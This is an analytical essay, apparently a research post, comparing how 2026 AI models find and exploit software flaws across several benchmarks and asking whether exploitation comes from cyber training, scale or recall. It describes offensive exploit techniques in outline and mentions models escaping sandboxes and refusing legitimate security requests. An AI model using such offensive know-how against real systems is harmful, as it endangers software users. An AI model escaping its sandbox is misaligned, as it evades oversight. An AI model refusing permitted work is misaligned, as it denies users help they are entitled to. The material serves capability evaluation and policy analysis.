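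*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on LessWrong, suggests another explanation, that curl is well maintained and gives attackers few openings. In the comments, someone from AISLE objected that the company had found six more vulnerabilities in curl after Mythos Preview had finished. The reply was that AISLE had been scanning curl for months, while Mythos Preview had essentially one try. Both points seem right. Mythos Preview clearly missed real flaws, but the two systems didn't have the same time and money, so the comparison can't show which is better at discovery.

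A more recent case points the other way. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, had already used early access to OpenAI's security programme to clean up the code before submitting it to Anthropic's free scanner. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the maintainer describes receiving 372 reports about two weeks later, none of them false alarms. One person maintains radare2's million or so lines of code as a hobby, so it probably had far more flaws left than curl. The scanner also ran each suspected flaw to confirm it, and the maintainer gives that software much of the credit.

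How much discovery improved in April therefore remains uncertain, and so does the size of exploitation's lag. Exploitation caught up a great deal if discovery barely improved, but by less than the exploit benchmarks suggest if discovery jumped as well.

### Results since the summer

By September, Mythos 5.1 had a nearly perfect score on the Firefox test, producing full exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, up from 221 for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic. This is the same type of test in which two easy flaws accounted for most of Mythos Preview's success, and models can still choose which crash to work on. The 98% score therefore shows that Mythos 5.1 almost always finds some way to exploit the engine, not that it can exploit 98% of the flaws.

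On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 achieved code execution in 222 of 410 runs (54%) on the same V8 flaws as before, with the defences on.

Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test comes closest to measuring both skills at once. It uses about 830 entry points into open-source programs. The model must find a flaw without hints about where to look, then exploit it as far as it can. Scores range from causing a memory error to taking control of what the program does next. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Mythos 5 (80.0%) and Claude Opus 5 (79.4%). But it reached the top score on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Claude Opus 5.

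Discovery was flat across these models while exploitation improved. The differences between the three discovery scores are small enough to be chance. Discovery may have stayed flat because around a fifth of the entry points contain nothing the models could reasonably find, in which case the test can no longer detect better discovery.

The two success rates can still be far apart. In the same test, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in nearly four out of five trials but took control in only about one in fifty. Some of that gap must come from flaws that can't be exploited. The Firefox test lets a model pick the most promising of many crashes, whereas in this test it must work with whatever it finds behind each entry point.

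Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The company says the model is better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). If so, models still had room to improve at discovery, even though the older tests had stopped showing it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put GLM-5.2's cyber ability at about the level of Opus 4.6. These estimates cover cyber skills in general, so the lag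 in exploitation may be longer.

Its successor GLM-5.3, released in August, was trained on cyber tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, at reproducing crashes on CyberGym, but came third behind them on ExploitBench. This reversal could indicate separate abilities, but it isn't very convincing because the results come from the model's developer and CyberGym scores are close to the maximum, where crashes from the wrong flaw can change the ranking.

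Epoch AI's researchers then tried GLM-5.3 on complete browsers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each exploit would have let an attacker read files on a person's computer if that person merely visited a web page. The computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

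This result is more realistic than the tests on Firefox's JavaScript engine because the browser's own protections were in place. In the most recent versions, the flaw addressed by Mozilla's published fix wasn't enough to get past those protections, so the model also used a second, undisclosed flaw. Exploiting a well-defended program can therefore require more vulnerability discovery. The $1,000 excludes most of the preparation, since the researchers spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google Chrome and failed to compromise it. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

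### How long the lag lasted

On Firefox's JavaScript engine, the lag was about two months, measured from Opus 4.6's discoveries in February to the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. It could have been longer, because earlier models could also find flaws, or shorter, because Anthropic had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar change over the same period, and say that the strongest models from February could barely write exploits even with most defences off.

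The two-month lag may also be unusually short. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, a model that good would otherwise have arrived around November, and the lag would have been closer to nine months. People limited to open-weight models did experience a similar lag. They had to wait until August for GLM-5.3, and its attacks on complete versions of Firefox came in September and October.

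The answer also depends on the target. The table gives the best results for each type of target, and the judgements in the last column are approximate.

| Target | Finding or triggering flaws | Exploiting them | The lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox | 22 Firefox flaws found by Opus 4.6 in February | 181 of 250 attempts in April, 245 in a similar test by September | About two months, and nearly gone when the model can choose the flaw |
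| V8 with its defences on | 37 of 41 flaws triggered by Mythos Preview | 18 of 41 flaws in the spring, 54% of runs by September | At least two months, and only partly closed |
| Windows kernel, starting from a patch | 18 of 21 flaws triggered by Mythos Preview | 8 of 21 by the same model | Partly closed by Mythos Preview, still complete for Opus 4.8 in June |
| Linux kernel | PoC supplied | At most 22 of 193 with defences off, and 8 of those 22 with them on | Still large in May |
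| Open-source programs, with no hints | A flaw in about 79% of trials | Full control on 17 of about 830 entry points | Still large in September, though many flaws may not be exploitable |
| Complete browsers | Published fixes supplied | Six versions of Firefox by GLM-5.3, none of Chrome | Closed for Firefox by October, open for that model on Chrome |

The Linux kernel was one of the hardest targets, partly because many of its flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control. Its heap is also noisy and its crashes are uninformative, so an agent can write and test code quickly and still learn very little from each attempt.

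## Models that were not trained on cyber tasks

The rapid improvement in exploitation during 2026 could have come from deliberate training on cybersecurity tasks or from models getting better at programming. Anthropic's releases offer a rough test. The company says it tried to weaken cyber skills in Claude Opus 4.7 and kept cyber tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. If a model needs such tasks to learn exploitation, these models should have stayed bad at it as their coding improved. Instead, full exploits on Anthropic's Firefox test rose from 22 in 250 attempts for Opus 4.8 to 131 for Opus 5.

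This comparison is a natural experiment. The models also differ in size and in other ways that Anthropic hasn't disclosed, and some of these differences could produce the same results.

### The attempt to weaken Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, about a week after it announced Mythos Preview. It said that during training it had experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. This is close to a direct attempt at separation, since the aim was presumably to lower cyber skill and leave everything else intact. In its short description, Anthropic did not specify whether it removed text, left out tasks, penalised exploits or did something else.

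Whatever the method was, Opus 4.7 wasn't worse at cyber tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. On CyberGym's crash-reproduction tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 67%, according to *Section 3*, while Anthropic reports 73.1% for Opus 4.7. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.7 produced a full exploit in 3 of 250 attempts and gained at least some control over the processor in 35.2%. *Firefox 147*, an online summary of Anthropic's earlier results, reports 15.2% for Opus 4.6 on the latter measure. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the two models' cyber skills to be similar.

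The Firefox improvement may be smaller than it appears. Sonnet 4.6's score doubled from 4.4% to 8.8% when Anthropic reran the test for a later system card. If Opus 4.6 had gained as much from a rerun, it would have scored about 30%, not far below Opus 4.7.

The results also can't show that the attempt failed. Opus 4.7 was a better model in general, which could have hidden a loss of cyber skill. To measure any loss, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way but without the reduction, and it hasn't published such a comparison.

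Results from the next model, Opus 4.8, make it hard to believe that the reduction held back exploitation in particular. Its odds of a full Firefox exploit were about eight times those of Opus 4.7, while its odds on CyberGym were only about 1.4 times as high. This is weak evidence of a rebound in exploitation after Anthropic stopped suppressing it. But Anthropic found the two models roughly equal on OSS-Fuzz, its test of finding and then exploiting unknown flaws. Opus 4.7 also got further with its best flaws there, reaching the second-highest of five grades on three targets, while Opus 4.8 never got past the middle grade.

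### Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. Anthropic says much the same of Sonnet 5, from its smaller and cheaper line. Mythos 5, released in June between the two Opus models, was the company's strongest model at cyber tasks at the time.

The table shows how the four models did on three of the tests. "Some control" on Firefox includes the full exploits. The ExploitBench column counts successes in 410 runs, half of which had extra prompting.

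| Model | OSS-Fuzz, found a flaw | OSS-Fuzz, full control | Firefox, some control | Firefox, full exploit | ExploitBench, code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 54.5% | 0 targets | 33 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 410 |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% or 38.5% | 0 targets | 172 of 250 | 22 of 250 | 2 of 410 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 targets | 218 of 250 | 131 of 250 | 99 of 410 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 targets | 225 of 250 | 221 of 250 | 132 of 410 |

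Anthropic's cards give two conflicting success rates for Opus 4.8 at finding flaws. The Opus 4.8 card lists a failure rate of 61.5% of targets, and the Opus 5 card gives a success rate of 38.5%. But the Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 cards give 61.5% as the success rate. Someone probably swapped successes and failures. The higher success rate is more plausible, because Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as slightly less capable than Opus 4.8 on this test, and at 38.5% Opus 4.8 would have been well behind Sonnet 5.

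Odds make it easier to compare improvements that start from different levels. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 had 22 successes and 228 failures, so its odds of a full exploit were about 0.10. Opus 5's odds were 131/119, or 1.10, and Mythos 5's were 221/29, or 7.6. Opus 5's odds were about 11 times Opus 4.8's, and Mythos 5's were about 7 times Opus 5's. The next table gives the odds ratios for the other results.

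| Result | Opus 5's odds compared with Opus 4.8's | Mythos 5's odds compared with Opus 5's |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, found a flaw | 2.4 times (6 times with the lower figure) | 1.0 times |
| OSS-Fuzz, full control | No ratio, since Opus 4.8 had no successes | 3.3 times |
| Firefox, some control | 3.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Firefox, full exploit | 11 times | 7 times |
| ExploitBench, code execution | 65 times | 1.5 times |

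Exploitation clearly improved a lot without cyber training. The figure of 65 is very rough because it depends on just two successes by Opus 4.8, but even a cautious estimate would put the increase above tenfold. In the version of ExploitBench with extra prompts, Opus 5 also demonstrated slightly more of the 16 abilities per attempt than Mythos Preview (10.14 against 9.90). Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because of its cyber skills, and by late July a general-purpose model that the company had avoided training on cyber tasks could do as well on this test.

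Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but well behind at exploiting them. If that is right, skill at discovery came with general ability, while the last part of exploitation needed something that Mythos 5 had and Opus 5 lacked.

### Tests where the gap was smaller

The size of the gap depends on the test. In ExploitGym, models try to turn supplied crashes into code execution. Anthropic published the results only as a chart, which thezvi interprets in *Claude Opus 5* as showing that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours per flaw but fell behind when they had six. Mythos 5 seems to have used the extra time better, which might reflect persistence on long tasks more than special knowledge of exploits.

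For these ExploitGym results, Anthropic had each model judge whether its own exploits used the intended flaw, so a more lenient model would score higher. Anthropic also used 869 flaws, slightly fewer than the original benchmark.

The UK institute AISI found almost no overall difference between early versions of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, in 8 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 6 of 10. On "Doing Life", a better-defended network, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. Neither completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

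The ranges mostly measure a different skill from exploit development. AISI builds them around weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which a model has to find and combine in the right order. It can often do this without turning a memory flaw into control of a program. The close results are consistent with Opus 5 being weaker specifically at writing difficult exploits.

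But the gap is larger on CyScenarioBench, another test of multi-stage attacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 completed 47.0% of the challenges, Opus 5 33.7% and Opus 4.8 24.4%. The security company Irregular developed this benchmark to test planning and recovery from errors over a long operation. Mythos 5's advantage therefore wasn't confined to exploitation, and some of it may come from being better at long, complicated work.

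### Whether discovery had reached a ceiling

The argument that Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in exploitation depends heavily on one result, their nearly equal rates of finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz. If both models had already found almost every flaw they could, those rates would be weak evidence that they are equally good at finding flaws.

Scores stayed flat from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, which already suggested such a ceiling. Anthropic chose entry points with a known crashing input, so in principle a model might succeed on all of them. But the models had to attack fully patched software, where those inputs may no longer work.

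Suppose, purely for illustration, that only 82% of the entry points lead to a flaw that the models could find. Taking the more plausible figure for Opus 4.8, the success rates among those entry points would be:

- Opus 4.8: 61.5 / 82 = 75%
- Opus 5: 79.4 / 82 = 97%
- Mythos 5: 80.0 / 82 = 98%

The odds of finding a flaw would then have risen tenfold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, almost exactly as much as the odds of a full Firefox exploit, so the apparent difference between the two skills would disappear for that pair of models.

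A ceiling on the score would make the comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 useless. Even if Mythos 5's odds of finding a flaw were seven times Opus 5's, the score would have risen only from 79.4% to 81.6%. With about 830 entry points, chance could easily hide a difference that small. Without a ceiling, the same sevenfold increase would have raised the score to about 96%, which the test would have clearly detected.

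*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes running Anthropic's models on roughly 7,000 entry points in an older version of the test, where scores were well below the maximum. Opus 4.6 produced 150 to 175 crashes of the mildest grade and about 100 of the next grade, but took full control of no targets. Mythos Preview roughly doubled discovery, with 595 crashes across those two grades, while exploitation jumped to full control of ten targets.

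### The last step of an exploit

Anthropic also uses the Firefox results as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, because the two models gained some control over the processor about equally often. This seems mistaken, because gaining that control is already part of exploitation. The test doesn't measure discovery, since Anthropic gives the models the crashes at the start.

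The partial scores show that Opus 5 fell behind Mythos 5 in turning partial control into a full exploit. Of the attempts that gained some control, Opus 4.8 turned 13% into full exploits, Opus 5 turned 60% and Mythos 5 turned 98%. In the toy contacts program, failing at this stage would be like making the processor jump to a chosen address but finding nothing useful to run there.

On OSS-Fuzz, the first step of exploitation improved about as much as discovery did between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 was at least able to corrupt memory by writing to it on 18.2% of targets, and Mythos 5 on 32.4%. Mythos 5's odds of getting that far were 2.2 times Opus 4.8's, and its odds of finding any flaw were 2.5 times as high. Only full control increased much more, from no targets for Opus 4.8 to 13 for Mythos 5.

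If there is a break in these results, it comes late in exploitation, not between finding a flaw and exploiting it. This counts against the idea that exploitation as a whole is a separable skill. Such a late gap could come from specialised knowledge that models need only at that point, or from the length of the task, since a model that makes slightly more mistakes per step will fail much more often by the end.

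The two exploitation tests also improved by different amounts. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the log-odds of success rose by 2.4 on Firefox and 4.2 on ExploitBench. From Opus 5 to Mythos 5, they rose by 1.9 on Firefox but only 0.4 on ExploitBench. If both tests measured a single ability, one could be more sensitive to it than the other, but the same test should show the larger gain each time. Here, the larger gain was on ExploitBench the first time and on Firefox the second. The differences look too large to be due to chance, though repeated attempts at the same flaws make it hard to be precise.

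This is evidence against a single ability that determines performance on every task. It isn't evidence for a single exploitation skill, because both tests measure exploitation. Opus 5 was fairly close to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, and the most likely explanation is that the tests reward different things. On Firefox a model can pick the easiest flaws, while on ExploitBench it has to exploit the flaw it is given.

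### Whether the Mythos models had cyber training

The comparison is evidence about cyber training only if Mythos 5 received some, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. The cyber chapter of the Mythos 5 card doesn't indicate whether it did, and the training section describes only public web pages, other datasets, model-generated text and a general stage of further training.

The developer of Mythos Preview says it did not explicitly train the model in exploitation. Carlini and colleagues add that the general improvements that made the model better at exploitation also made it better at fixing vulnerabilities.

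If neither Mythos model had cyber training, the lack of it can't explain why Opus 5 was worse at exploitation, because Opus 5 and the Mythos model it was compared with would both lack it.

But the statement about Mythos Preview is weaker than the one about Opus 5. A company can include security exercises among thousands of programming tasks without explicitly trying to produce an expert exploit writer. Anthropic says it intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and the word "avoided" suggests that the company's usual training might have included some. So it is quite possible that the Mythos models practised on a modest number of cyber tasks and the later Opus models didn't, but this is a guess based on wording.

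### Size, and a comparison with Sonnet 5

Mythos 5 may simply be a larger model than Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5's parameter count, architecture and training data as undisclosed. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Companies usually charge more for models that cost more to run, which suggests that Mythos 5 is larger. But prices also depend on what customers will pay.

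Neither Sonnet 5 nor Opus 4.8 was trained on cyber tasks, but they differed much more in exploitation than in discovery. Compared with Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 had about 1.3 times the odds of finding a flaw in OSS-Fuzz, but more than 14 times the odds of gaining some control in Firefox. Opus 4.8 also produced 22 full exploits in Firefox, while Sonnet 5 produced none. Anthropic found the same pattern of similar discovery and very different exploitation between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. The gap in exploitation between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 remains even with the lower discovery figure for Opus 4.8, which would make Sonnet 5 the better of the two at finding flaws.

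Anthropic kept cyber tasks out of the training of both models, so cyber training can't explain this gap. Differences in size or general ability are the obvious candidates. They could also explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, so that gap is weak evidence that Mythos 5 learned something special from cyber training.

Sonnet 5 was better at coding than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but reproduced fewer crashes on CyberGym (52.7% against 65.2%). On OSS-Fuzz, it found flaws on more targets (54.5% against 31.6%), although at least one of the models in that comparison ran on older agent software. The OSS-Fuzz result makes the CyberGym drop weaker evidence that crash reproduction depends on cyber training that Sonnet 5 missed.

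Refusals could explain the CyberGym result. When either Sonnet model caused a crash, it was the right one about four times in five, but Sonnet 5 caused no crash in 35% of tasks, compared with 21% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic turned off its external safeguards for this test, but the models could still decline tasks themselves. In separate tests of cyber-related coding requests, Sonnet 5 refused more often than Sonnet 4.6, including when the requests were legitimate. Anthropic doesn't say how many CyberGym tasks Sonnet 5 refused.

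### Equal at coding but not at exploitation

Opus 5 seems to have matched Mythos 5 at coding while producing far fewer Firefox exploits. If so, general ability can't fully explain the difference in exploits. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a coding benchmark, and Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Opus 5 also beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, another set of software tasks.

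This is close to the comparison that could rule out a single ability, and it is some of the best evidence in these releases that exploitation draws on something beyond ordinary coding skill. The match is imperfect because the weaker Opus 4.8 answered whenever either model's safeguards blocked a Frontier-Bench request. Fable 5's safeguards are much stricter, so the substitution may have lowered its score more.

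These benchmarks leave out the kind of coding most relevant to exploitation, since general coding tests often involve adding features or repairing ordinary applications. Even if the models had scored the same, Mythos 5 might have been better at low-level debugging or at keeping track of a complicated program over many hours. A fairer comparison would match the models on compiler bugs, memory errors and operating-system code before testing their exploits.

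### The gap after two more months

Opus 5.5 seems to have closed the gap, which Mythos 5.1 had first widened. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox and ExploitGym. In its card for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Anthropic says the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test it reported.

The card's summary for Opus 5 states that Anthropic didn't train it specifically for cyber tasks, but the summary for Opus 5.5 contains no such statement. Anthropic may have changed its policy or just not repeated the point, and the result would be much more informative if the company clarified which. If it kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training too, then the gap in exploitation closed with the next general improvement, which would be strong evidence that a model can become very good at exploits without practising them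 deliberately.

### Cyber models from other companies

OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber is a special version of GPT-5.5, a general model, so comparing the two might show the effect of cyber training. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 81.9% on CyberGym and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, a difference of one or two tasks out of 1,507.

GPT-5.5-Cyber seems to be mainly a more permissive version of GPT-5.5 for approved users, rather than a model that OpenAI taught much more about hacking, as the name might suggest. OpenAI's announcement illustrated the differences between its versions of GPT-5.5 with requests that each would accept or refuse. An improvement in exploitation might also not show up on CyberGym at all.

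AISI's tests of the ordinary GPT-5.5 support the view that cyber skill can come from general progress. In those tests, the model performed about as well as Mythos Preview and became the second to complete a simulated attack on a company network. According to The Decoder, AISI increasingly sees such skills as a by-product of improvements in autonomy and programming. This is an interpretation of the trend, since AISI doesn't control how OpenAI trains its models.

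However, GPT-5.5 was far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. With extra prompts, it demonstrated 4.44 abilities per attempt, fewer than Opus 4.8's 5.56. A model can be excellent at attacking a poorly defended network and still be unable to get through V8's defences.

GLM-5.3 did have cyber training, so it allows the opposite comparison. It compared better with its rivals on CyberGym than on ExploitBench, but the reverse should have happened if cyber training mainly produced exploitation skill. This single case is only suggestive, because GLM-5.3's developer may have trained it mostly on finding and reproducing flaws, and the model may also be weaker in general.

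### Leaving out tasks but keeping the text

Leaving cyber tasks out of training doesn't remove the offensive security literature from the pretraining data. Anthropic trained Opus 5 on public web pages, among other sources, with a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. The company mentions removing duplicates and classifying data but not removing writing about exploits, so the training data presumably included many exploit write-ups and papers on exploitation techniques.

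By early April, Mozilla had repaired the Firefox flaws used in Opus 5's tests, so the model's training data could include the repairs and any discussion of them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge more generally that when a test uses known vulnerabilities, it can be hard to tell a new capability from a remembered solution.

Opus 5's results show that a model can become good at exploitation without being deliberately trained on cyber tasks. But Opus 5's training data probably included the offensive literature, and a model trained just as much on programming tasks without that literature might do much worse. None of Anthropic's releases tests this possibility.

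It is also unclear how much relevant practice Anthropic left out, since ordinary debugging tasks can build some of the same skill. Anthropic describes an early test in which Opus 5 traced a bug in a popular package manager to its root cause and fixed a case that the human-written patch had missed.

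## Whether models recall known techniques or work them out

If Opus 5 wrote its exploits mostly by recalling techniques from the offensive literature, filtering that literature out of its training data could weaken it a lot. Filtering would do much less if the model worked the techniques out from the target's source code or by trying things in a debugger.

These three sources of an exploit leave different evidence, though none of it is conclusive.

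| Source | Evidence that a model used it | Why the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of text | It exploits well-documented flaws but not similar undocumented ones | The documented flaws may also be easier |
| Reasoning from source code | It exploits a flaw that has no public exploit | It may be combining techniques it remembers |
| Trial and error | It succeeds more often with more attempts, and less often without a debugger | More attempts also mean more chances to remember something useful |

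A model could also remember a finished exploit for a particular flaw, which would make a benchmark score misleading, or only a general technique such as heap grooming. Knowing general techniques is ordinary expertise, and it is mainly what people who want to filter the literature on offensive security hope to remove.

### Exploits that nobody had published

The V8 flaws in ExploitBench are public, so a model might reproduce an exploit from its training data. Lee and Brumley caught 429 submissions that relied on a fixed address, and none earned credit. But a well-written exploit computes its addresses at run time, so a memorised one could still earn credit. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that they haven't ruled out memorisation in every case.

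The researchers conclude from the transcripts that the models were remembering types of flaw and ways of building primitives, much as a human expert would. In the more reliable runs, a model read the patch, identified the rule that the flaw broke, and worked from that rule to build its primitives.

The benchmark's instructions may have encouraged the models to work this way. They tell each model that it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability, must ignore whatever it thinks it knows, and should explain its thinking as it goes. A model that remembered an exploit might therefore have described its work as though it had started from the patch.

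Flaws without a public exploit are better evidence. Attackers had already used one of them, CVE-2024-0519, but nobody had published a report on it or a working PoC. Human researchers had tried to reproduce it for over a year without success, according to Lee in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. Mythos Preview reproduced and exploited it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41417* (2026) reprints Lee's account of the transcripts, in which the model reasons through the flaw, tests hypotheses, debugs, and writes helper programs. Lee compares this to the work of a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. With no published exploit to copy, the model seems to have relied on both reasoning and trial and error.

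CVE-2023-6702 is harder to interpret, because people had already exploited this flaw and discussed it publicly. KAIST Hacking Lab's talk abstract, *From the Vulnerability to the Victory*, is about one such exploit, which was the second valid entry in v8CTF, Google's reward scheme for V8 exploits. Cheng and colleagues report that the publicly known exploits depended on chance, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time.

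Lee recognised the plan behind it from a private discussion with the person who wrote an earlier v8CTF exploit. The two had quickly dropped the plan because it was so complex. Lee says there was no public information about this specific technique.

If that is right, Mythos Preview didn't get the plan from a document, though it may have read about the flaw and how earlier exploits used it. The experts had also thought of the plan but rejected it because it looked too difficult to carry out. Mythos Preview probably added the ability to carry out a long and delicate plan without a serious mistake, which is closer to good engineering than to inventing a technique.

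Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, highlights a third case, in which Mythos Preview wrote the first exploit for CVE-2024-7965 that works on x86-64, the type of processor in most PCs. The people who reported the flaw hadn't managed to write one. Brumley judges the model comparable to a well-trained specialist but not to the very best human experts. These three successes were selected from 41 flaws, so they show what the model can do at its best but not how often it does something new.

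### The flaws that stopped weaker models

The type of flaw was a good predictor of how far the public models got. Several gained primitives from type errors in WebAssembly, but none did from flaws in V8's compiler.

Lee and Brumley attribute this to reasoning. A model with the patch can follow a WebAssembly flaw from beginning to end, because the relevant code is mostly in one place. They think most of the models couldn't reason through the compiler's rounds of optimisation, whose order can determine whether a program reaches the flaw. Many failed runs ended with turns left over, which fits this explanation.

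However, the WebAssembly route is also the documented one, so missing knowledge would produce the same pattern as weak reasoning. Separating the two explanations would require comparing flaws that are equally complicated but differ in how well they are documented.

A lack of feedback could be a third explanation. Compiler flaws rarely cause a crash, so a model that is experimenting may get no sign that it is close.

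For Mythos Preview, the type of flaw seemed to matter much less. Its 18 full successes included six WebAssembly type errors and three flaws in the compiler group. The other nine came from a set of older flaws that Lee and Brumley don't break down by type, so there is fairly little evidence that it could handle compiler flaws just as well.

Larger models from Anthropic also tended to get further than smaller ones. If they were all trained on roughly the same text, gaps in the smaller models' training data can't explain the difference. But larger models usually memorize more of their training data, especially details that appear only a few times, so their advantage could come from memory as well as reasoning.

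### Heelan's experiments with a new flaw

Testing models on a previously unknown flaw rules out a remembered exploit. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, from January 2026, describes such a test on QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. Heelan built an agent on Claude Opus 4.5 that found the flaw, then asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to exploit it.

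Each agent received a report on the flaw, a PoC, standard debugging tools and a program that checked whether its exploit worked. According to *Anamnesis*, the technical write-up of the experiments, the instructions included nothing about QuickJS internals or exploitation techniques. Heelan wanted to see what the models could do without guidance.

GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 produced more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios, which varied the protections and what the exploit had to achieve. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 succeeded in four of the five Heelan gave it. Most successes took less than an hour. Each run had a limit of 30 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

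The agents first turned the flaw into a way to read and change the program's memory. Since nobody had published an exploit for the flaw, Heelan says the agents had to work this out by reading source code, debugging, and trial and error.

Getting past the protections looks more like something the models could have remembered. Opus 4.5 got round CFI by targeting return addresses, which that version of CFI didn't protect. In another scenario, where the processor kept a protected copy of the return addresses, called a shadow stack, both models used function calls that got round both CFI and the shadow stack. These gaps are well known to exploit writers, and Heelan stresses that the agents found no new general way to defeat any of the protections. Human exploit writers usually don't either, and reuse the same gaps.

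In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a file even though a shadow stack blocked return-oriented programming, a sandbox prevented it from starting another program, and Heelan had removed the interpreter's functions for handling files. It succeeded by chaining seven function calls through a mechanism that normally cleans up when a program exits. This took just over three hours and cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents Heelan ran in parallel.

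The approach was new to Heelan, who couldn't find a written example of it but wouldn't be surprised if professionals and people who enter hacking competitions already knew it and had never written it down. This is the folklore problem that Dullien described. If a technique is missing from the public literature, the model probably didn't read about it, but someone may still have thought of it before.

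Heelan's main conclusion is that an agent can search for an exploit by trial and error on its own, because it can experiment on a copy of the target and a program can quickly check each attempt. As the tasks got harder, Heelan could keep finding solutions by using more tokens, and the budget ran out before the models stopped improving. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* similarly argues that mitigations that mainly make exploitation tedious are now useless, because an agent can keep improving its exploit by itself.

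That seems too strong for difficult targets. QuickJS has less than a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is much simpler. Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) reports that in the spring, Claude Opus built a full exploit chain for the outdated version of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. This took a week, 2.3 billion tokens and $2,283, and a person spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends. Those dead ends suggest a weakness at long tasks more than missing knowledge, although some of the person's help may have been knowledge of exploitation.

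### Adding knowledge, practice or structure

Another way to find out what a model lacks is to supply it and measure the improvement. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on exploits for more than 4,500 known flaws. A stronger model had first rewritten the exploits and added reasoning that led up to them.

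The test covered flaws that weren't in the training set. The model received a description of each flaw and wrote an exploit in a single attempt, without running anything. Another model, GPT-5.2, then compared each exploit with a published one and scored it out of 26.

On 46 flaws that let an attacker run code over a network, fine-tuning raised the average score by about 43%, from 6.58 to 9.38. On 22 path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files in restricted folders, the average score fell from 13.53 to 10.18.

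More than half of the 43% gain came from two criteria, avoiding harmful side effects and giving reproducible instructions, so the model did not become 43% better at exploitation. The score for targeting, which measures whether the exploit addresses the real cause of the flaw, rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. After training on thousands of exploits, the model still mostly failed to fit one to a new flaw. Qwen3-30B, a larger model without this training, scored 10.44.

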